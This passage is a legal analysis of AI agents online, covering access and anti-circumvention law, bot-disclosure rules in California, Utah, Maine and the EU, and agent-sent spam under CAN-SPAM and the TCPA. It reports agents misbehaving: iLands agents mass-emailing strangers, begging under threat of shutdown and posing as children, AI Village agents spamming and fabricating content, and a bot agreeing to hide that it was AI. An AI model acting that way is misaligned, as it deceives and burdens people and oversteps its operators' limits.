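The legal risk is greater when a site has closed an operator's account and the agent gets back in with someone else's login. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction of David Nosal, whose associates had used a current employee's password to enter their former employer's database after it had revoked their access. An operator who knew about a ban and sent an agent to get around it would struggle to argue that the access was innocent.

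The law is less clear about new accounts when a site requires registration but accepts anyone who fills in the form. The closest case is probably *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), about researchers who planned to create fictitious profiles on job sites to test for discrimination. A federal trial court in Washington, D.C., concluded that merely breaking the sites' terms in this way would not violate the CFAA. Otherwise, it said, each website would become "its own criminal jurisdiction". The decision is encouraging for an operator whose agent has signed up on a site that allows only humans to register, but it doesn't bind other courts. Lying on a form to get money or goods can also be fraud, even if it doesn't violate the CFAA.

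### Trespass to chattels

Platforms can also sue for trespass to chattels, a much older claim for interference with movable property, which website owners apply to their servers. In 2000 eBay won an injunction against Bidder's Edge, an auction search service whose software was sending it about 100,000 requests a day. This was a small share of eBay's traffic, but the judge was concerned that other companies would do the same if Bidder's Edge could continue.

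California's Supreme Court made trespass claims harder to win in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). A former Intel employee had sent six rounds of critical emails to as many as 35,000 of the company's staff. Intel objected to what the messages said and to the time employees spent on them, but its computers worked normally. The court held that a trespass claim requires damage to the system or some impairment of how it works.

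By that standard, one agent that opens one account and browses at about human speed does not trespass, even if the platform has told it to leave. The same goes for the organiser's 60 emails to venues. A provider whose agents make millions of visits could be trespassing, especially if the platform can show slower pages or extra server costs. Goldman thinks such cases force a difficult choice. Server operators need to be able to fend off attacks, but if the law backs every objection they make, people could incur serious liability just by visiting a site without checking its rules.

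### Ticket-buying software

Congress passed the Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016, or BOTS Act, to address automated ticket buying. It applies to tickets for public events at venues that hold more than 200 people. It prohibits getting around a security measure that a seller uses to enforce its ticket limits or the order in which people may buy. It also prohibits reselling tickets obtained this way if the reseller took part in the evasion or should have known about it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general enforce the Act.

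The Act forbids circumvention itself, so it avoids the argument over who "accessed" the website. That argument was already a problem in 2007, when Ticketmaster successfully sued RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers buy scarce seats. Goldman wonders whether the Ninth Circuit's reasoning would have required Ticketmaster to pursue the brokers instead. Alternatively, he suggests, RMG's defeat may show how Amazon could beat Perplexity on other legal grounds.

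In August 2025 the FTC sued Key Investment Group, a Maryland ticket broker, under the Better Online Ticket Sales Act. The FTC alleged that the company had used thousands of Ticketmaster accounts, many in fictitious names or other people's names, to buy more than 379,000 tickets in a little over a year. For one Taylor Swift concert with a limit of six tickets per buyer, it allegedly used 49 accounts to buy 273. The FTC also said that the company hid its internet addresses and used banks of SIM cards to receive Ticketmaster's verification codes. Key Investment Group had already gone to court to dispute the FTC's reading of the Act, arguing that it was aimed at bots and that the company didn't use them. However, the Act's prohibition doesn't mention bots, so the FTC could pursue someone who opened all those accounts by hand.

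Few people who ask an agent for two concert tickets are doing anything like this, and an agent that waits in the queue and stays within the ticket limit should be fine. But if the seller uses a CAPTCHA to keep software out of the queue and the agent solves it, the operator might violate the Act even with only two tickets, because the Act covers evading a measure that protects the order of sale, whether or not the buyer exceeds the limit.

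### ByteDance's phone agent in China

China had a similar conflict in December 2025, when ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, and the phone maker ZTE released a phone with ByteDance's Doubao agent built in. With the phone owner's permission, the agent could look at the screen and tap buttons in other companies' apps. Within days, users reported that WeChat, Tencent's messaging app, was logging them out. Some shopping and payment apps also resisted the agent. ByteDance turned off the agent's use of WeChat and then restricted what it could do in financial apps and games.

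Chinese law gives platforms a different claim from the one that failed against Perplexity. Since October 2025, China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law has expressly prohibited businesses from evading another company's technical protections to obtain its data, if doing so harms that company and disrupts competition. A court applying that rule would focus more on how ByteDance obtained the data and how this affected Tencent than on whose device opened WeChat. Under the Ninth Circuit's approach, the phone's owner would probably count as the app's user, and ByteDance as the supplier of a tool.

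## Telling people that they are dealing with a machine

An agent with a legitimate account can still mislead the people it writes to. A venue manager who gets a friendly email about a birthday party will probably assume a person wrote it. Someone may have to correct that assumption, depending on where the manager is, what the email is for and, in California, what the operator intended.

### What California's SB 1001 prohibits

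In 2018 California passed the first American bot-disclosure law, meaning a law that makes people who use automated communication say that it is automated. The sponsor was worried about fake followers and automated political posts on social media. National Law Review's *WHEN AI FEELS HUMAN* (2026) describes the law as requiring disclosure from any bot that communicates with a person in California. The text of *Senate Bill No. 1001* (California Legislature, 2018), in force since 1 July 2019, is much narrower. Someone breaks it only by:

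1. using a bot to communicate with a person in California online,
2. intending to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity,
3. doing this to knowingly deceive the person about the content of the communication, and
4. aiming to encourage a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote in an election.

A bot here is "an automated online account" whose actions or posts are all, or substantially all, "not the result of a person". The definition depends more on the account than on the software. A Dot that writes from its own email address would fit it fairly well. An agent that sends ten messages from an account its operator has used by hand for years might not, because most of the account's activity came from the operator. An article from ABTL (2019), an association of trial lawyers, makes a similar point about customer service accounts where an employee takes over after a few automated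 exchanges.

An operator could also argue that everything an agent writes is "the result of a person" because a person set the task, but then hardly any bot would fall under the definition, since somebody starts them all. The digital rights group EFF, which helped to amend the bill, reads the definition as excluding holiday auto-replies and scheduled tweets. A person wrote those messages in advance, whereas the events organiser never saw the 60 emails to venues.

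The intent requirement protects most ordinary operators. Suppose the organiser's agent writes under the organiser's name and asks, truthfully, what a room for 80 guests costs. The manager is mistaken only about who wrote the email, not about its content, so the organiser hasn't broken the law, even if they hoped the manager would think a human wrote it. If the agent invents a cheaper offer from another venue to get a discount, the content is deceptive and the aim is a sale. A prosecutor would still have to show that the organiser intended the deception, which is hard if the agent made up the offer unprompted.

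SB 1001 applies to whoever uses the bot, whether to buy or to sell. *I Smell a Bot*, a comment in the Houston Law Review, points out that the law creates no liability for those who merely build one. A provider is therefore liable only if it uses the agent for its own sales.

Disclosing that a bot is a bot is a complete defence to a claim under SB 1001. The disclosure must be clear, conspicuous and reasonably designed to inform the people the bot deals with, but it doesn't have to name the operator. It also doesn't excuse a lie under other laws, so an operator could still face a fraud claim if its agent says it is an AI and then invents a rival offer.

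### The ten-million-user threshold and private email

SB 1001's prohibition applies to communication "online", a term the law defines without a minimum number of users. EFF and the ABTL article were mistaken in saying that the law targets only platforms with at least 10 million monthly US visitors or users. That threshold comes from the definition of "online platform", which covers public-facing sites and applications of that size. The term appears only in a later clause, under which the law places no duty on the platforms' service providers, such as web hosts.

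The threshold is left over from an earlier draft. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1001 (Hertzberg)* (2018) describes a version that required large platforms, then defined as those with 50 million users, to investigate reports of undisclosed bots, normally within 72 hours. Lawmakers dropped that duty but kept the definition of a large platform, with a lower number of users. An agent that deceives someone can therefore break the law on a small booking site as well as on Facebook.

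It is unclear whether the law covers private email. California's *Business and Professions Code section 17940* still defines a communication as "online" if it appears on a "public-facing" website or application. A message in someone's inbox doesn't appear in public, but anyone can sign up for Gmail, which makes it a public-facing application in the ordinary sense, and the definition doesn't expressly require the message itself to be public. A private message on LinkedIn is easier to bring within the law because it is sent through a social network. Operators would be unwise to assume that email is exempt, since the legislature didn't write an exemption for it.

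### Who can enforce SB 1001

SB 1001 sets no penalty of its own. According to the law firm note *I Am Robot* (Perkins Coie, 2019), the statute gives private citizens no right to sue, but California's attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per violation under the state's Unfair Competition Law.

Private citizens can still sue under the Unfair Competition Law if they have lost money or property through an unlawful business practice. *People v. Robots* (Stricke, 2020) recommends using this law, along with ordinary claims for deceit, against undisclosed bots. A venue that cut its price because of an invented rival offer might have such a claim. A homeowner who was only annoyed by an email would not, and planning a private party may not count as a business practice.

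### The wider duty in AB 410

*Assembly Bill No. 410* (California Legislature, 2025) would have removed most of these limits. Anyone using a bot to communicate autonomously would have had to make sure the bot disclosed what it was in its first message, answered truthfully when asked and didn't try to pass as human. This duty would have applied regardless of the message's purpose or the operator's intent. Public prosecutors could have sought $1,000 per violation.

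The bill also redefined "bot" to cover accounts and applications that a reasonable person could take for human and that run substantially on generative AI. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025) explains that the bill used the word "autonomously" to exempt bots with some human oversight. An organiser who read and approved each email could probably have left out the disclosure. That seems sensible, because the organiser would have adopted the words as their own.

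The Assembly passed AB 410 by 77 votes to 2, and Microsoft supported it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025). The bill's last recorded action was on 29 August 2025, when it stalled in the Senate Appropriations Committee. CCIA, a technology trade association, noted that the bill would carry over to 2026, but the two-year session ended on 31 August 2026. AB 410 has almost certainly lapsed, so SB 1001 is still California's general rule.

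### Customer service and consumer sales

California's AB 1609, signed on 28 September 2026, bars businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue from representing a customer service chatbot as human. They must disclose the chatbot if a reasonable person would probably be misled. Under the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), they must also make a good-faith effort during business hours to connect customers with a person within 15 minutes or offer an appointment within one business day. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 for an initial violation and $10,000 for each later one, but private citizens can't sue under the law. It should take effect on 1 January 2027, the usual date for California laws signed this year.

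AB 1609 covers agents that companies use to serve customers, so it doesn't require a customer's own agent to identify itself when it contacts a company. It also exempts communication channels reserved for other businesses. Under AB 1609, the organiser's agent could therefore write to a hotel chain without disclosing that it is a machine, while the chain's chatbot might have to disclose this when replying to an individual customer.

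In Utah, a supplier using generative AI in connection with a consumer transaction has to disclose the AI if the individual makes "a clear and unambiguous request" to know (*Required disclosures*, Utah Code, 2025). A question like "Is this really Sam?" might not be clear enough. In what the law calls high-risk interactions, members of regulated occupations have to disclose it without being asked. A safe harbour in the same chapter of the Utah Code (2025) protects anyone whose AI identifies itself as AI at the outset and throughout. The wider Utah act is due to expire in July 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* (2025).

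Maine has the strictest of these state rules for ordinary sales. *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot to engage in trade* (Maine Revised Statutes) covers chatbots and "any other computer technology" used to trade with a consumer. If a reasonable consumer might believe they are dealing with a human, the business must clearly tell them that they aren't. This duty applies even if the business didn't mean to deceive and the consumer didn't ask. A violation counts as an unfair trade practice. But the law protects consumers, so it probably wouldn't help a venue contacted by a customer's agent.

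### Comments and requests to public bodies

SB 1159, which California's governor signed on 30 September 2026, deals with agents that write to the government. It amends seven sets of rules on public records, open meetings, rulemaking, environmental review and coastal planning so that "person", "member of the public" and similar terms no longer include AI systems or autonomous agents. An agent can't claim in its own name a right to records or to comment at a meeting. The change should also take effect on 1 January 2027.

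The bill followed a campaign against a plan to phase out gas appliances in Southern California. The regional air district received more than 20,000 comments generated through an AI-powered advocacy platform, and its board rejected the plan. When staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, at least three said they had not written, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159 (Cabaldon)* (2026). Agency insiders thought the comments had almost certainly influenced the vote. This is good evidence that the number of comments can affect a decision, but so few denials can't establish how many of the 20,000 were forged.

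Records requests have a similar weakness. The California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee warned in *SB 1159 (Cabaldon)* (2026) that an agent could file thousands in an afternoon, each requiring a search and a reply by a deadline.

People may still use agents for their own dealings with government, but according to GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), the volume and frequency must be "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person". The organiser should be able to have an agent draft and send one comment on a city's noise rules. Forty differently worded comments would be harder to defend, though the law sets no numerical limit. The express permission covers only natural persons. A company can still request records, but it has less assurance that its agent may do so.

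SB 1159 prohibits knowingly using AI to falsely represent that a natural person took part. This would cover using AI to submit 500 comments in the names of neighbours who know nothing about them. The bill doesn't require people to disclose that AI helped with a comment, and the prohibition has no penalty of its own. Agencies may use the AI-detection tools that another California law requires large providers to supply, but the Assembly committee describes those tools as checking audio, images and video, so they may be of little use for a plain written comment.

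Oakland Privacy opposed the bill because officials could use it to dismiss critics as AI. This is a fair concern, since a fluent letter from a real resident can look much like a generated one. Agencies would do better to contact the supposed sender than to guess from the writing.

### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

The European Union places its main duty on the provider. Under Article 50(1) of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, providers of AI systems intended to interact directly with people must design them so that those people are clearly informed, by the first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with AI. The duty also covers providers outside the EU that offer their systems there. Article 50 has no exemption for free, open-source systems, so software such as OpenClaw isn't excluded just because it is free. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover,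 and the higher figure applies to large companies.

There is an exception if the use of AI is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", taking the context into account. An organiser who opens ChatGPT and gives a Dot a task plainly knows what it is, but the venue manager who receives the Dot's email does not. The Act protects the "natural persons concerned", a phrase that isn't limited to the provider's customers, so the better reading is that the manager has to be told.

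A provider might argue that its agent is intended to interact with its user and only incidentally with anyone else. That argument is hard to defend for a product advertised as able to send email or arrange meetings. It is more plausible for a coding agent that someone has connected to a mailbox for a purpose the provider never had in mind.

Article 50(1) places a duty on the provider but no matching duty on the operator. If the provider builds in a disclosure and the operator tells the agent to delete it, the provider may still have complied with the article. An operator that does this to sell to consumers could face a claim under EU rules on misleading commercial practices. A provider could help by making the disclosure hard to remove.

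### Four undisclosed messages compared

The table covers cases where the agent doesn't identify itself, a person dealing with it could take it for human, and nobody asks whether it is a machine. The California column treats the new 2026 laws as in force.

| Case | California | Utah and Maine | EU, Article 50(1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A business's agent emails a consumer to sell something | SB 1001, if the operator means to deceive about the content and email counts as "online" | Maine: yes. Utah: generally not until the consumer asks | Yes, against the provider |
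| A customer's agent asks a business about a purchase | SB 1001, on the same conditions | Probably neither | Yes, if a person deals with the agent |
| An agent replies to a stranger on social media | SB 1001, if the reply is deceptive and meant to affect a sale or an election | Maine: only in trade with a consumer. Utah: generally not until the consumer asks | Yes, against the provider |
| An agent sends a comment to a public body | SB 1159, if the operator knowingly presents it as coming from a person who took no part | Neither | Unclear, because a single comment may not be an interaction |

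In the United States, an agent that sends an honest purchase enquiry without disclosing that it is a machine usually breaks none of these laws. Purchase enquiries are the kind of message a personal agent is most likely to send.

### What disclosure does to the response

Voluntary disclosure has not filled the gap. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent agents and found that most did not disclose by default that they were AI. The index relied largely on public documentation, so it may have missed some disclosures, and it predates Muse and Dots.

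Recipients can't easily tell whether they are dealing with a machine. The Assembly committee's analysis of AB 410 cites an experiment by Radivojevic and colleagues (2024) with 1,000 participants, most of whom couldn't tell human social media posts from a bot's. It also describes how WIRED got a customer service bot from Bland AI to agree to hide from a patient that it was AI. Whether an agent tells the truth about being AI can therefore depend on its operator's instructions.

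Businesses have a financial reason not to tell customers that they are dealing with a machine. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Luo, Tong and colleagues reported a field experiment that randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to sales calls from a chatbot or a human worker. A chatbot that didn't identify itself as one sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones. Disclosure before the conversation cut purchases by more than 79.7%. Customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curter and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

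The experiment is old by the standards of this technology, and the calls were highly structured. People who use agents every day may mind them less, and the researchers found a smaller effect among customers with experience of AI. Still, an operator who expects to lose even a fifth of replies will be tempted to leave the disclosure out. The result also supports a legal duty to disclose, because the information evidently matters to customers if so many of them behave differently once they have it.

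However, disclosure doesn't always have much effect. For *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. They told some participants that an AI had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, although nearly everyone who saw a label believed it.

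The experiments differ in that a customer on a sales call has to decide whether to keep talking, whereas a participant reading a policy argument can judge it from the text. Disclosure will probably help a homeowner decide whether to answer an agent. It is less likely to protect someone from a persuasive but misleading message, so rules against deception are still necessary.

### Can a government make an agent identify itself?

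The First Amendment limits the US government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. EFF argued in 2018 that bots often carry the speech of real people, including artists and parodists. It also warned that a law covering every bot would lead to demands that account holders prove they are human, which would threaten anonymous speech. EFF raised a similar objection to AB 410, arguing that a disclosure rule should be limited to malicious or deceptive bots.

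The Assembly committee replied that AB 410 left bots free to discuss anything once they had identified themselves, and that courts routinely uphold disclosure requirements. It also relied on a concurring opinion in a 2024 case about social media moderation, in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that constitutional protection may weaken as software makes more of the choices itself. One justice's suggestion doesn't bind lower courts, but it fits agents fairly well, because the organiser decided to look for a venue but didn't choose the wording of the 60 emails.

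EFF's objection is stronger against a law that covers every purpose than against one limited to commerce, because the government has more room to regulate commercial speech, and deceptive commercial speech gets little protection. *I Smell a Bot* concludes that SB 1001 would probably survive a challenge, but that its election clause is more vulnerable than its commercial one.

In a related dispute, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, vetoed a bill on 20 November 2026 that would have made generative AI systems display a warning that their output may be inaccurate. Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, reported that she objected to its "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach", which would have covered artistic work that nobody expects to be factual. Trade groups representing OpenAI, Meta and others had lobbied against the bill on constitutional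 grounds.

The veto mainly suggests that legislators should specify which situations worry them. It isn't a court ruling, and a warning about accuracy differs from a statement of identity, because it makes little sense to ask whether a poem is "inaccurate", but whether an agent sent an email normally has a factual answer. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to temporarily block a California law that requires companies to disclose information about their training data, finding that xAI had not shown its free-speech claim was likely to succeed, according to Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). AI disclosure laws are therefore not certain to fail in court, though that ruling came early in the case and concerned a different kind of disclosure.

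A disclosure duty limited to agents that contact strangers on their own, and that people could mistake for humans, seems defensible. It would not cover parody accounts or people who use AI to polish a letter. It would also avoid SB 1001's main weakness, which is that prosecutors must prove the operator's intent.

### What a good disclosure contains

A useful disclosure states that an AI agent is writing, whom it is acting for and how to reach a human. The organiser's agent could write something as short as "I'm an AI agent writing for Maple Street Events. To reach a person, call the number below."

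SB 1001 requires only a statement that the sender is a bot, which isn't much use to a homeowner who wants to complain. The operator's name lets the recipient check whether the business exists and decide whether to deal with it. California already requires some automated phone calls to begin with a live person giving the name, address and telephone number of the business. Disclosure doesn't satisfy the separate rules on consent and opting out of messages.

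An agent should state that it is an AI at the top of its first message, where the recipient will see it before replying. "Sent with AI assistance" in a footer is too vague, since it could describe a person who used a spellchecker. The agent should repeat the disclosure when someone new joins the exchange, because they may not read the earlier messages. It should also answer truthfully whenever someone asks whether it is an AI.

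The human contact listed has to reach a person. If replies to the address go back to the agent, the venue manager can't use it to check whether the organiser agreed to spend $4,000. For a small operator, a monitored phone number or mailbox is enough if whoever answers can see what the agent wrote and has the authority to correct it.

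## Sending messages and placing calls to strangers

By September 2026, journalists, lawyers and academics were getting emails from AI agents that offered to work for them or simply asked for money. The agents came from iLands, a platform where people create agents that look for paying customers on their own. Their earnings are meant to pay for the computing that keeps them running. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) lists offers to fact-check an article for $20, point out small problems in out-of-print maps and describe what street-view pictures show. Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) describes more than a dozen messages offering research for around $25, all sent within three days to a freelancer who does that kind of research for a living.

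Tangermann (2026), in *AI Has Learned to Panhandle*, reported that other agents sent emails asking for $20 and warning that they would be shut down without it. Some of the agents posed as children. Jeff Sebo, a New York University professor who studies whether AI systems could be conscious, told Koebler that he had received about 40 iLands emails in a week. Nearly all of them began by mentioning his research, and most asked for money in some way.

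Kaixin Tang, the founder of iLands, apologised to Sebo and wrote that a review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration behind these emails". iLands added an unsubscribe link that stops all email from the platform. Tang said the company was still reviewing limits that would apply across agents.

Tang's explanation is plausible, but it isn't much of a defence. iLands set up thousands of agents that need money and can search the web and send email. Under those conditions, many of them will find the same people without anyone telling them to. The likeliest targets are people who write publicly about AI and list an email address.

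Agents under the same pressure have sent similar emails elsewhere. Schneier, in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, published a message from an agent that said it had 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10. By the agent's account, its operator had forbidden it to borrow the operator's identity, forge documents or claim to be human, but those rules did not stop it from writing to a stranger.

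### Why a limit on each agent fails

Capping how many emails each agent can send may still leave people with too many. Suppose a platform has 5,000 agents, and each sends its limit of five emails a day to the same group of 2,000 people. Those people would receive 25,000 emails a day, an average of 12.5 each, even though no single agent's activity looks excessive.

Forbidding agents to write to the same person twice would barely help, because an agent sending five emails a day needs 400 days to get through all 2,000 people once. To bring the total down to one email per person per week, the platform would have to limit each agent to one email every 17 or 18 days. An agent with a good reason to contact three dentists this afternoon then couldn't do so.

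Agents also pose a problem for spam filters. Kgomo, in *When the Senders Are Machines*, notes that Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks spam, defines it as unsolicited *bulk* email. One tailored message doesn't look like bulk, and an agent can word every message differently. Kgomo received an iLands email that named a software project's competitors, criticised its marketing and offered a short memo on the subject within 72 hours. It disclosed that the writer was an AI and ended with "no is a complete answer". The email was better than most sales pitches, which is partly why it was a problem. Kgomo points out that people can quickly reject a generic pitch but need time to assess a plausible criticism of their own work.

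### Limits across agents, stop lists and approval

An effective limit has to count the emails each recipient gets. Before sending an email, the platform checks how many its agents have recently sent to that person, and holds the new one if the total is too high. With a limit of one unsolicited email per person per week, the 2,000 people would get at most 2,000 a week in total instead of 175,000. Replies to someone who has already answered wouldn't count.

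The platform still has to decide which agent gets the weekly slot. First come, first served would reward whichever agent writes fastest, so it would be better to give priority to messages that an operator has personally approved. The platform would also need to recognise that one person may have several addresses.

A shared stop list goes further by recording people who don't want to hear from any agent. A platform can run one for all its agents, as iLands now does in effect with its unsubscribe link. A list shared among platforms would save people from refusing each platform separately, but it needs protection from spammers, who value working email addresses. Platforms could check addresses against the list without being able to download it.

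In 2003, Congress told the FTC to plan a national do-not-email registry. In 2004, the FTC advised against creating one, partly because spammers might use it as a source of addresses and nobody could reliably tell who had sent an email. Email authentication has improved since then, so a registry deserves another look for companies that run agents openly, though it won't stop messages from operators whom nobody can identify.

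The remaining safeguard is for a person to approve first contact, and it matters whether they approve each recipient and message or only the overall task. Sloan (2026), in *Laying it on thick*, describes a flood of email that appears to come from people telling an AI to find 500 writers and YouTubers and write to each of them from the operator's account. Those operators approved the task, but probably without looking at the 500 names or messages. Kgomo draws a similar distinction between reviewing an article and approving the emails sent to research it, in the case of an agent that presented itself as a journalist and said a human reviewed what it published.

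AI Village, a project of the non-profit Sage, gives AI agents computers, email accounts and open-ended goals. For one week in December 2025, the goal was to do random acts of kindness. An act counted only if the agents got confirmation that someone appreciated it. According to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), they sent hundreds of unsolicited thank-you emails to software developers and teachers. (A Claude model wrote much of that account, which carries a warning that it may contain inaccuracies.) The agents kept careful records proving that each email was sent, but had very little evidence that anyone appreciated them.

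Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, reconstructed one case from the project's logs. An agent found the email address of Rob Pike, who helped create the Go programming language, by adding ".patch" to the web address of a code change on GitHub. This can reveal an email address that the author's profile doesn't show. The agent then spent several sessions working out how to fill in and send a Gmail message. Pike responded furiously, and Guido van Rossum, who created the Python language, replied "Stop" to the email he received.

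The organisers told the agents not to email anyone who hadn't contacted them first. They soon banned comments and proposed code changes on GitHub too, because the agents had begun preparing those instead. Adam Binksmith, an organiser, admitted that the email rule should probably have come earlier. Agents in the project had already sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks. Most of the emails contained errors or fabrications, but the agents had also made up most of the addresses.

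Willison argues that taking up a stranger's time should always be a human decision. He first thought the organisers should have disabled the email accounts instead of relying on instructions, then realised that an agent with a browser could register a free account elsewhere. An operator therefore needs to block outgoing email from the known account until someone approves it, and to give the agent instructions that cover any other accounts it might open.

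Requiring approval for every first message would slow some useful agents, but the events organiser could reasonably approve one list and one draft for all 60 venues, which takes a few minutes. Messages to the 15 homeowners deserve closer review because those people never offered their houses for hire.

### What counts as commercial email in the United States

The U.S. federal CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 lets a business email strangers without their permission, as long as the message meets certain conditions and the business stops when told to. The Act applies to an email whose "primary purpose" is to advertise or promote a commercial product or service, according to the U.S. Code's *Controlling the Assault of Non-Solicited Pornography and Marketing* (2022). A single email can violate the Act, which sets no minimum number of messages. The Act also covers email to businesses, as the FTC stresses in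 its guide.

Many agents' emails mix a sales pitch with other content. The FTC's test is whether a reasonable reader would take the subject line as advertising, or would conclude from the body that advertising is the main purpose. The position and amount of sales material matter. One of the iLands emails to Tedium had the subject "Your 404 page repeats a myth I busted (receipts inside)" and corrected a story about the origin of the 404 error. The agent then said that making such corrections was its job. The correction was effectively a free sample of its work, so the email was probably commercial.

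Other iLands emails are easier to classify. An agent called Valdris was plainly promoting a product when it asked a games publication to announce its five-page adventure for *Dungeons & Dragons* (Codega, 2026, *An “AI Agent” is begging us to buy their D&D module*).

A commercial email must meet these requirements:

1. The sender's name, address and routing information are accurate.
2. The subject line doesn't mislead the reader about the content.
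3. The message makes clear that it is an advertisement.
4. It gives a valid postal address, which can be a registered post office box.
5. It explains how to opt out, and that method works for at least 30 days.
6. The sender honours an opt-out within 10 business days and doesn't pass the address on.

Opting out can't cost money or take more than a reply or a visit to a single web page. The iLands emails sent before the unsubscribe link existed would have broken the Act if they were commercial and didn't explain some other way to opt out. A polite line about accepting "no" might not be a clear enough notice. Including a postal address is awkward for someone running an agent from home, but leaving it out is a violation even if the rest of the email is honest.

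### Who initiates an email and who is the sender

The Act gives different duties to an email's initiators and its sender. Someone *initiates* an email by originating it, transmitting it or getting another person to do so. The *sender* is an initiator whose own product, service or website the email promotes. An email can have more than one initiator, and both the company that transmits it and the company it promotes may be liable.

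If an operator's agent emails strangers to sell the operator's consulting, the operator is most naturally both initiator and sender. It is less clear whether the company that runs the agent is also an initiator. The Act exempts "routine conveyance", which protects an ordinary email service that automatically carries a message, but only if "another person" has identified the recipients or provided their addresses. An iLands agent picks its own recipients, so arguably no other person has identified them, and iLands might be an initiator too. OpenAI would face the same argument if a Dot found its own sales leads and wrote to them. A provider could reduce this risk by having the operator confirm the list of recipients.

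The definition of "sender" also has the same weakness as a per-agent limit, because an opt-out applies only to email from that sender. If 5,000 operators each sell their own agent's services, a recipient who refuses one of them has no clear right under the Act to stop email from the other 4,999. An unsubscribe link that covers all of iLands therefore probably does more than the Act requires.

### Penalties

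According to the FTC, each unlawful email can bring a civil penalty of up to $53,088. Agencies normally raise such penalties every year, but Vought (2026) told them in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* to keep the 2025 amounts because a government shutdown had interrupted the inflation data. The maximum penalty for 40 unlawful emails is more than $2 million, though a small operator would almost certainly pay far less.

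State attorneys general can seek up to $250 per message, generally capped at $2 million. Internet access providers harmed by spam can also sue, usually for up to $25 per message. Ordinary recipients cannot sue under the Act, so neither Sebo nor the homeowners could. Some states let recipients sue over deceptive commercial email, including California, which allows $1,000 per message.

In state and provider lawsuits, a court can triple the damages for what the Act calls aggravated violations, and agents could quite easily commit two of these. One is using automated means to register several email or user accounts and sending unlawful commercial email from them. The other is sending such email to addresses that software collected from a website with a notice that it doesn't share them for mailing. For example, if an agent opens three accounts to get around a sending limit and its commercial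 emails lack the required postal address, a court could triple the damages for that omission.

To win damages, a state must normally prove that the defendant knew or should have known about the violation. Tang's statement that nobody directed the emails could help iLands defend messages sent before the complaints, but it would be less useful for any its agents sent afterwards. Courts may reduce damages for a defendant that took reasonable care to prevent violations, which gives platforms a financial reason to adopt limits that apply across agents.

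### Unwanted email that isn't advertising

The organiser's 60 venue enquiries probably fall outside CAN-SPAM, because the Act covers emails that promote a product, and the organiser is writing as a buyer to ask what a room costs. The messages to the 15 homeowners are probably exempt for the same reason, although the homeowners are more likely to resent them. If both are exempt, the organiser's agent could send a thousand such emails without including a postal address or an opt-out.

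AI Village's thank-you emails weren't advertising either. An agent that only begs for $20 may fall outside the Act, because asking for a donation doesn't obviously promote a commercial product or service. If the agent offers to check a fact in return, the Act probably applies. This is a poor distinction, since the recipient loses about as much time either way. Begging with a false story could still be fraud.

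The exemption made more sense when a personal enquiry took a few minutes to write, which limited how many anyone would send. But it is hard to extend the law without also restricting people who write to a shop, a landlord or a member of Congress. A rule that covered only automated first messages, set a high threshold and required senders to stop on request would affect fewer of them.

### Telephone calls and texts

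The rules for calls are much stricter. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice". In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone networks, ruled that AI-generated voices are artificial. The law firm Mintz (2024) notes that the ruling took effect at once and includes voices that imitate a real person. The FCC also confirmed that the Act applies when a live employee on the call chooses which recordings to play, so having a person supervise the agent doesn't necessarily avoid the Act's consent rules.

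The consent a caller needs depends on the type of phone called and what the call is about. This table is based on the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026) and omits emergencies and special exemptions.

| Telephone called by an AI voice | The call advertises something | The call doesn't advertise |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile | Prior written consent | Prior consent, which can be oral |
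| Home landline | Prior written consent | Generally no consent |
| Business landline | Generally no consent | Generally no consent |

Venue enquiries are treated differently by phone. The organiser's agent can generally ring a hotel's landline to ask for a price, but it needs consent to call a homeowner's mobile with the same question, even if its instructions include the words "not advertising". A venue that publishes a mobile number for bookings has arguably agreed to calls about bookings, though an operator takes some risk by relying on this. The agent must also identify the caller.

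An agent's text has no artificial voice, so the TCPA's consent rule for automated messages applies only if the agent uses an autodialer, meaning equipment that generates numbers randomly or in sequence. An agent that looks up 15 particular homeowners probably isn't using one. Sales texts can still violate the rules of the national Do Not Call Registry, which people can join for free to opt out of sales calls and texts.

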